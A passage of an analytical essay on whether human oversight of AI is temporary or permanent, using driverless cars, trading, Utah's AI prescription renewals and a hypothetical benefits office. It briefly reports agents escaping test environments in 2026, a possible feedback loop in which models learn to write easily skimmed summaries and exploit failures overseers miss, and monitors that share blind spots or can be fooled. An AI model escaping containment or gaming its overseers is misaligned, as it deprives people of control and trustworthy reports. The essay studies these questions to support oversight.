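A cream that irritates the skin usually does less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, even though starting a treatment sounds riskier than renewing one. If a patient has a severe reaction, the state also requires the company to report it within 24 hours and have physicians review every prescription again. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes a wider plan to have outside evaluators oversee such pilots.

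### The terms the cases share

Regulators in these three fields have made similar demands, and the FDA's clearance of the eye-screening software IDx-DR follows much the same pattern.

| Term | Driverless cars | Algorithmic trading | Utah's renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Conditions stated in the safety case | Limits on price, size and total exposure | About 190 drugs, existing prescriptions only |
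| Safe fallback | Pull over and stop | Block or cancel orders | Pass the case to a doctor |
| Staged evidence | Simulation, test track, road trials | Tests off the market, then a limited release | Review of every case before, then after, then of a sample |
| Monitoring | Recorded data and reports from service | Real-time alerts and supervision | Monthly reports to the state |
| Responsible party | Manufacturer | Trading firm or broker | Company and a named physician |

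The fallback may matter more than the system's accuracy because a machine that can safely stop, as IDx-DR can, doesn't have to guess. But few fallbacks are safe in every situation. A stopped taxi can block an ambulance, and a firm that cancels all its orders may be left holding shares it was about to sell.

Monitoring works best where failures are easy to see. A collision is obvious, and a trading firm's losses appear in its accounts within minutes. The harm from a wrongly renewed medicine may take months to appear, and may then look like the illness. If a hiring agent rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant and the employer will probably never learn that it made a mistake. Terms that rely on monitoring are therefore less reassuring when errors stay hidden, even if the system makes no more of them.

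Putting someone's name on a form is also not enough to make that person responsible. Every Doctronic renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims itself. But in the 2025 agreement, the state promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal if she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This protects her from being blamed for an AI error she had little control over. It also means that her name doesn't show that a doctor considered the case, so patients have to rely mainly on the company. Its terms of service originally denied any liability for malpractice, and in May the office proposed deleting that clause.

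A general-purpose AI agent would have difficulty meeting several of these terms. If it can browse the web, send emails and spend money, its operating domain is whatever its user asks for, and nobody can test a representative sample of that. A company could still apply the terms to one task at a time. For example, it might let the agent pay invoices below €500 to known suppliers, send all other invoices to an accountant, and raise the limit only after a few thousand correct payments.

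### Where the human work went

Driverless taxis still need people to do some of a driver's other work. Someone has to clean the cars, and a remote agent speaks to the police after a crash. Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty for its 3,000 taxis, which would need 3,000 drivers if they were all in service. Passengers can no longer ask a driver to help with a suitcase or wait while they find their keys.

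In trading, people have largely stopped approving individual orders. They now choose the strategy, set the limits, test the software and watch for alerts. They make fewer decisions, but each affects far more trades. An engineer who overlooks one server can bankrupt the firm, whereas a trader who mistypes one order might lose a few thousand euros.

If Utah's pilot reaches its third phase, physicians will no longer approve most renewals, though they will still see the roughly 28% that the AI refers to them. A pharmacist will still dispense the medicine. The agreement requires the AI's renewals to carry a label, and the pharmacist can send any of them to a physician. So a person would remain in the process, although she wouldn't have decided that the patient should keep taking the drug. She may not have time to question many renewals, since the state designed the pilot to change her work as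 little as possible.

As Mello points out, doctors use a prescription's expiry date to get patients to come in, and then check on other health problems. This check is useful, though it was never an official part of renewal. A man who needs more cholesterol tablets might mention a mole that turns out to be cancer. If an AI renewed his tablets, even without error, he would not have that conversation. Utah's agreement allows only a limited number of renewals before a patient has to see a clinician in person or by video, which keeps some of these visits but makes them less frequent.

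## Whether the need for oversight is temporary or permanent

Utah's agreement with Doctronic phases physicians out of routine prescription renewals, which makes sense if patients need a doctor's approval only until the AI has been shown to be reliable. Not everyone expects human oversight to end that way. Some writers think people will move from doing tasks to supervising the machines that do them. Others think people should never hand over full control, and still others think people already can't keep up with AI agents and need other machines to monitor them. These views lead to different predictions about the law, so recent legal changes partly test them.

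### Oversight until the evidence is in

On the most optimistic view, people oversee AI systems because nobody has enough evidence that the systems are reliable, and because lawmakers wrote most laws for human decision-makers. On this view, the need for oversight will end once testing provides that evidence and legislators adapt the law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports part of this view. It recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, so that their autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

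The argument that the need for oversight is temporary is most convincing for a narrow task that stays the same. If an eye-screening tool has a long record of correct results, a doctor who repeats its work adds little. The argument is less convincing for agents that people keep giving new kinds of work, because each kind needs its own evidence.

In their 2026 paper on agents, Mitchell and colleagues dispute the bolder claim that better training will make AI systems so dependable that nobody has to watch them. They object that this training often relies on human approval. A tired overseer may approve a plan because the explanation sounds fluent. If developers count that approval as a success, the next model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and overseers will then catch even less. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

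Developers can reply that they don't have to rely on approval. For example, they can check a payment agent against bank records. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on human preferences if someone audits the approvals independently, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. But for work such as legal advice, there is often no record to check against, so the developer has to rely on human judgement. And no test result would satisfy someone who believes that a worker facing dismissal is owed a human decision.

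### Slow adoption and supervisory jobs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect humans to stay in control of AI, and they don't think this requires a technical breakthrough. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

They argue that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work because its errors are serious and hard to foresee. One example is a hospital tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which pointed to the diagnosis in the tests but was no help in practice.

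Their other premise is that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so firms will pay people to control it. They conclude that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. In most settings, they argue, if people had to approve every action, they would either start approving without checking or lose out to a cheaper, less safe competitor. They prefer audits, automatic shutdowns, reversible actions and giving each system access only to what it needs.

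In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies or that people can control it with existing methods. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related problem. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that required thinking, but it isn't clear what work they would move to if machines did the thinking too.

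Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people with AI tools will remain a match for AI alone in most areas, because few tasks depend on superhuman speed. This is doubtful when people are checking an AI's work, since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggest that people often make results worse when the AI is better than they are. Their argument is stronger when people are deciding what the AI should do. A benefits office may have software that applies the rules perfectly, but somebody still has to decide how generous the rules should be, and skill at applying rules doesn't give the software the authority to choose them.

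The prediction of slow adoption looks weaker outside high-stakes work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label within a year of the order to double output. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their minds, though. Their reading list, *At a glance*, includes a June 2026 essay titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

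### Risk that grows with the control people give up

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of agent. At the lowest, the AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the highest, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes and runs its own code beyond any limits people have set.

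They argue that each added level of autonomy increases the harm that errors and attackers can do. A chatbot that misstates a bank balance misleads one customer, while an agent with access to the account could empty it. Greater autonomy also has benefits, such as saving time, but they find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, so they want developers to stop short of it. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake.

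One weakness of the paper is that it counts the ways things can go wrong without measuring how often or how badly agents at each level hurt people. Its evidence comes from product descriptions, news reports and earlier research. Keeping humans in control also carries risks, because people make mistakes. For example, a Waymo taxi illegally passed a school bus after a remote human agent gave it wrong information. If a machine makes fewer serious mistakes than the person it replaces, giving up control can reduce harm.

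Defenders of oversight can answer that someone first has to show that the machine makes fewer mistakes. Nobody can draw up a representative test for an agent that may write any program, the way an inspector can for a self-driving taxi that operates in one city. Riesen made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) similarly objects that he doesn't explain how anyone would validate that reliability.

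This answer is strong, but it covers fewer systems than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests. By their definition, a driverless taxi isn't fully autonomous, and neither is a coding agent that runs its programs inside a locked test environment. The coding agent is excluded only if it can't get out of that environment, and in 2026 several agents did get out of such environments.

### Machines that watch other machines

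An agent that takes one action per second takes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of each action in such work impossible "by construction". TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that security specialists have reached a similar conclusion. A 2026 commentary on Mondaq withdraws, for complex agents with serious consequences, advice its writer gave companies six months earlier to keep a human in the loop and a kill switch. It argues that people can no longer follow such agents, so machines should monitor them and report to people in terms they can act on, as factory safety systems do.

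According to Baum and colleagues, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning from the results. Under this proposal, machines take over most of the monitoring. For example, a finance director might forbid an AI agent to pay new suppliers more than €5,000. A second system would check each payment against that limit and the agent's usual behaviour, block clear violations, and send doubtful cases to her. She could stop the agent at any time.

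The monitor must be able to tell a harmful action from a merely unusual one, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 10,890 alarms, of which only 900, or about 8%, are real. The director's staff would need about 180 hours to check all the alarms at one minute each.

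In the same example, 100 harmful actions get past the monitor. A second monitor that also catches 90% would reduce them to 10 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it were another copy of the same model, it might miss the same 100. Anthropic had this problem when it put one AI agent in charge of another at its shop. The people at the top may also see only reassuring reports. Baum and colleagues, who favour limits set in advance, admit that written limits and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies an auditor without changing what the system does.

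Supporters of machine monitoring can reply that a monitor is easier to test than a person's attention. A company can plant 1,000 harmful actions, count how many the monitor catches, and repeat the test every night without fatigue affecting the results. It can also choose a monitor from another developer, or use a fixed rule that a clever message can't change. Machine monitoring can therefore replace human review wherever people can say in advance what a violation looks like, but people still have to decide what should count as one. The Mondaq commentary estimated that most of the necessary tools were at least a year away, which is a reason to keep agents within narrow limits for now.

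### A benefits office whose software beats its best official

Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, and the law requires an official to decide each one. The best official gets 5% of claims wrong. A panel has investigated a large sample in depth and shown that the office's software gets only 0.5% wrong. Even if every official were as good as the best one, they would make 5,000 mistakes a year, compared with 500 for the software.

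If officials ignore the software, the requirement causes 4,500 extra mistakes a year. If they see its recommendation first, the requirement reduces mistakes only when they correct more decisions than they spoil. Officials who catch half of the software's 500 errors must wrongly overturn fewer than 250 of its 99,500 correct decisions, or about one in 400. An official who errs on one claim in 20 when working alone could hardly manage that without agreeing with the software almost every time, and then she would catch few of its errors.

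Experts with good tools have the same difficulty. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

An official could still help if she knew something the software didn't. She might phone a claimant and learn that he left his job because of an illness he was too embarrassed to mention on the form. But she could make such calls whenever a form looked incomplete and give the answers to the software, without deciding the claim herself.

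The requirement would also make claimants wait longer. At half an hour per claim, the office needs about 30 full-time officials. If it can hire only 20, they decide about 66,000 claims a year, and 34,000 are still waiting at the end of the first year. A new claimant would then wait about six months, and might lose his home before anyone read his file.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses *Knodell*, a court case about SNAP, the American food benefit programme. Applicants faced long waits and couldn't reach staff. The paper calls this "emergent arbitrariness" because the harm came from the automated system as a whole, not from a single rule that clearly violated the right to a fair procedure. The case is also a warning against leaving claimants with nobody to talk to.

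Claimants might want a human decision anyway. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system that involved a human, roughly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10%. The right to a human review after rejection added about 16 points. Job seekers did not value this right more when errors were common, which suggests that they value an appeal for more than correcting mistakes.

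In the benefits office, the software's advantage is only 4.5 percentage points. At the rate in the experiment, that would increase preference for the software by about 6 points, far less than human involvement did. But the experiment tested error rates between 10% and 30%, and participants weren't told that a human decision might take six months. Someone who can't pay the rent may care more about a quick and correct answer than about human involvement. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), members of the public saw speed and consistency as advantages of automated decisions.

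Even if most claimants preferred an official, that wouldn't justify imposing one on the rest, because the office could tell each claimant the error rates and waiting times and let them choose. On these numbers, requiring a human decision would also leave more people with the wrong result. Someone who thinks the state owes every claimant a human decision could still defend the requirement, but would have to accept those extra mistakes.

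### If nobody can explain or appeal the errors

Now suppose the software gives no reasons and its decisions are final. Of its 500 mistakes, 300 are wrong refusals, while officials would wrongly refuse 3,000 people. If half of those 3,000 appealed and 80% of the appeals succeeded, 1,800 people would still be without money they were entitled to. The software would therefore leave fewer people wrongly refused, even though nobody could appeal its decisions.

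The total doesn't show who those people are. Perhaps the software misreads the income of foster families and refuses the same 300 every time they apply. A family wrongly refused by one official might get a better decision from another, but these families would have no one else to turn to. The office would also lose one of its best ways to find the fault. If the benefit rules changed, the proven error rate would no longer be reliable, and nobody might notice.

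This is a good reason to require a human appeal, but not a human decision on every claim. An official who doesn't know why the software refused a family's claim is in no better position to approve the refusal. On appeal, she can decide the case again from the family's documents without explaining the software. If the office refuses 30,000 claims and 3,000 people appeal, it could spend three hours on each appeal and still use less than a fifth of the time that deciding every claim would take.

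Appeals would also produce mistakes. Suppose 150 of the 300 wrongly refused families are among the 3,000 who appeal. With a 5% error rate, officials would correctly grant about 142 of those families' claims and wrongly grant about 142 others. Many people would accept one undeserved payment for each wrongly refused family that gets its money, and officials with three hours per case would probably make fewer errors.

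The missing explanation is a separate problem, because a family that doesn't know why it lost can't easily say what was wrong. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever deploys an agent owes an account of the harm it does, even if they were careful and can't reconstruct which factors led to the agent's decision. They call this *strict moral answerability* and distinguish it from blame. The head of the benefits office could tell the families what the software was supposed to do, how she had tested it, and what she would change. That might not satisfy a court. *Due Process on Hold* identifies defective notices and fully automated determinations as ways American benefits software has directly violated due process, and accurate software doesn't make either lawful.

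### How cost, staff shortages and accidents change the rules

Competition mostly pushes against oversight, because a firm that reviews every decision pays more than one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat, meatpacking and mining firms also raced to cut safety costs, until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. Competition can also reward care, as it has among driverless car companies. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind.

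That mechanism works when people can trace an injury to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause. Hiring and benefit decisions seem closer to social media, since wrongly rejected applicants rarely learn of the error. Market pressure will therefore probably do least to preserve oversight where errors stay hidden. Bauer argues that until the EU AI Act's postponed high-risk duties begin, only a firm's contracts could determine whether the human fallback it promises is real.

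A shortage of qualified reviewers could lead governments to loosen oversight rules or tighten them. Utah defended its pilot partly by pointing to patients who can't get an appointment, and a legislature that can't find enough reviewers may drop the requirement for them. But automation can also cause the shortage. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI agents may never acquire the skills to check them. After ten years, the benefits office might have appeal officials who had never decided an ordinary claim. A government that noticed this might require staff to decide some claims without the software, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to maintain skills.

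Accidents usually lead to stricter rules, but not necessarily to more human approval. Automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. American regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically and faster than a person could. People would be more likely to demand that humans make the decisions after an accident in which a machine took no account of someone's plea, such as a patient's objection to a wrong refusal.

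Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how American government added new procedures in each era without removing the old ones, partly because the groups that benefited from a procedure resisted its removal. Requirements for a professional's signature may be hard to abolish for the same reason. A rule that only a doctor may refuse treatment protects patients and also preserves work for doctors, who could defend the rule long after software had become better at making these decisions.

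### What each view predicts for the law

Singapore launched a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and had updated it twice by June, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The framework recommends defining when a person must approve an action, and combining human oversight with real-time automated monitoring. In the framework's case studies, agents may not take the riskiest actions at all. The table compares this and other changes with what we would expect under each view.

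| View | Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The need is temporary | Lawmakers drop human approval as systems prove reliable | Utah agreed to do so in stages, but doctors still approved every renewal in October |
| People move into supervision | Rules differ by sector, and people direct systems instead of making each decision | The rules for driverless cars and automated trading fit well |
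| Risk grows with the control people give up | The strictest limits apply to the most open-ended agents | Singapore's guidance partly fits, but the EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by use |
| Machines must monitor machines | Rules require automatic checks and a way to stop the system | EU trading rules require both, and Singapore recommends automated monitoring |

The expectation that oversight will fade as evidence accumulates has the least support so far. The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties, but neither did so because anyone had shown that the systems were reliable. California and several other states added requirements for human decisions in 2025 and 2026, when models were improving quickly. A defender could answer that the improved models haven't yet been proven reliable and that two years is a short time. Utah will provide a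 fairer test if it lets Doctronic send prescription renewals without prior review and publishes what happens to the patients.

The pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of separate rules for each sector better than it fits any single trend. Regulators have accepted machines that act alone in areas such as trading, where regulators can set limits and see failures quickly. Legislators have required human involvement mainly in decisions that take something away from a person, such as a job or medical treatment. But Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also the easiest to fit to mixed evidence, so the pattern supports it less than it seems.

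Companies may also change how they comply with the law more than the law's wording changes. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that legal requirements for "human oversight" can blur the difference between oversight and control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person approve every decision. A company could therefore replace its reviewers with monitoring software and one person able to stop everything, and argue that it still met the requirement. Whether it did would depend on that person's ability to recognise when to intervene.
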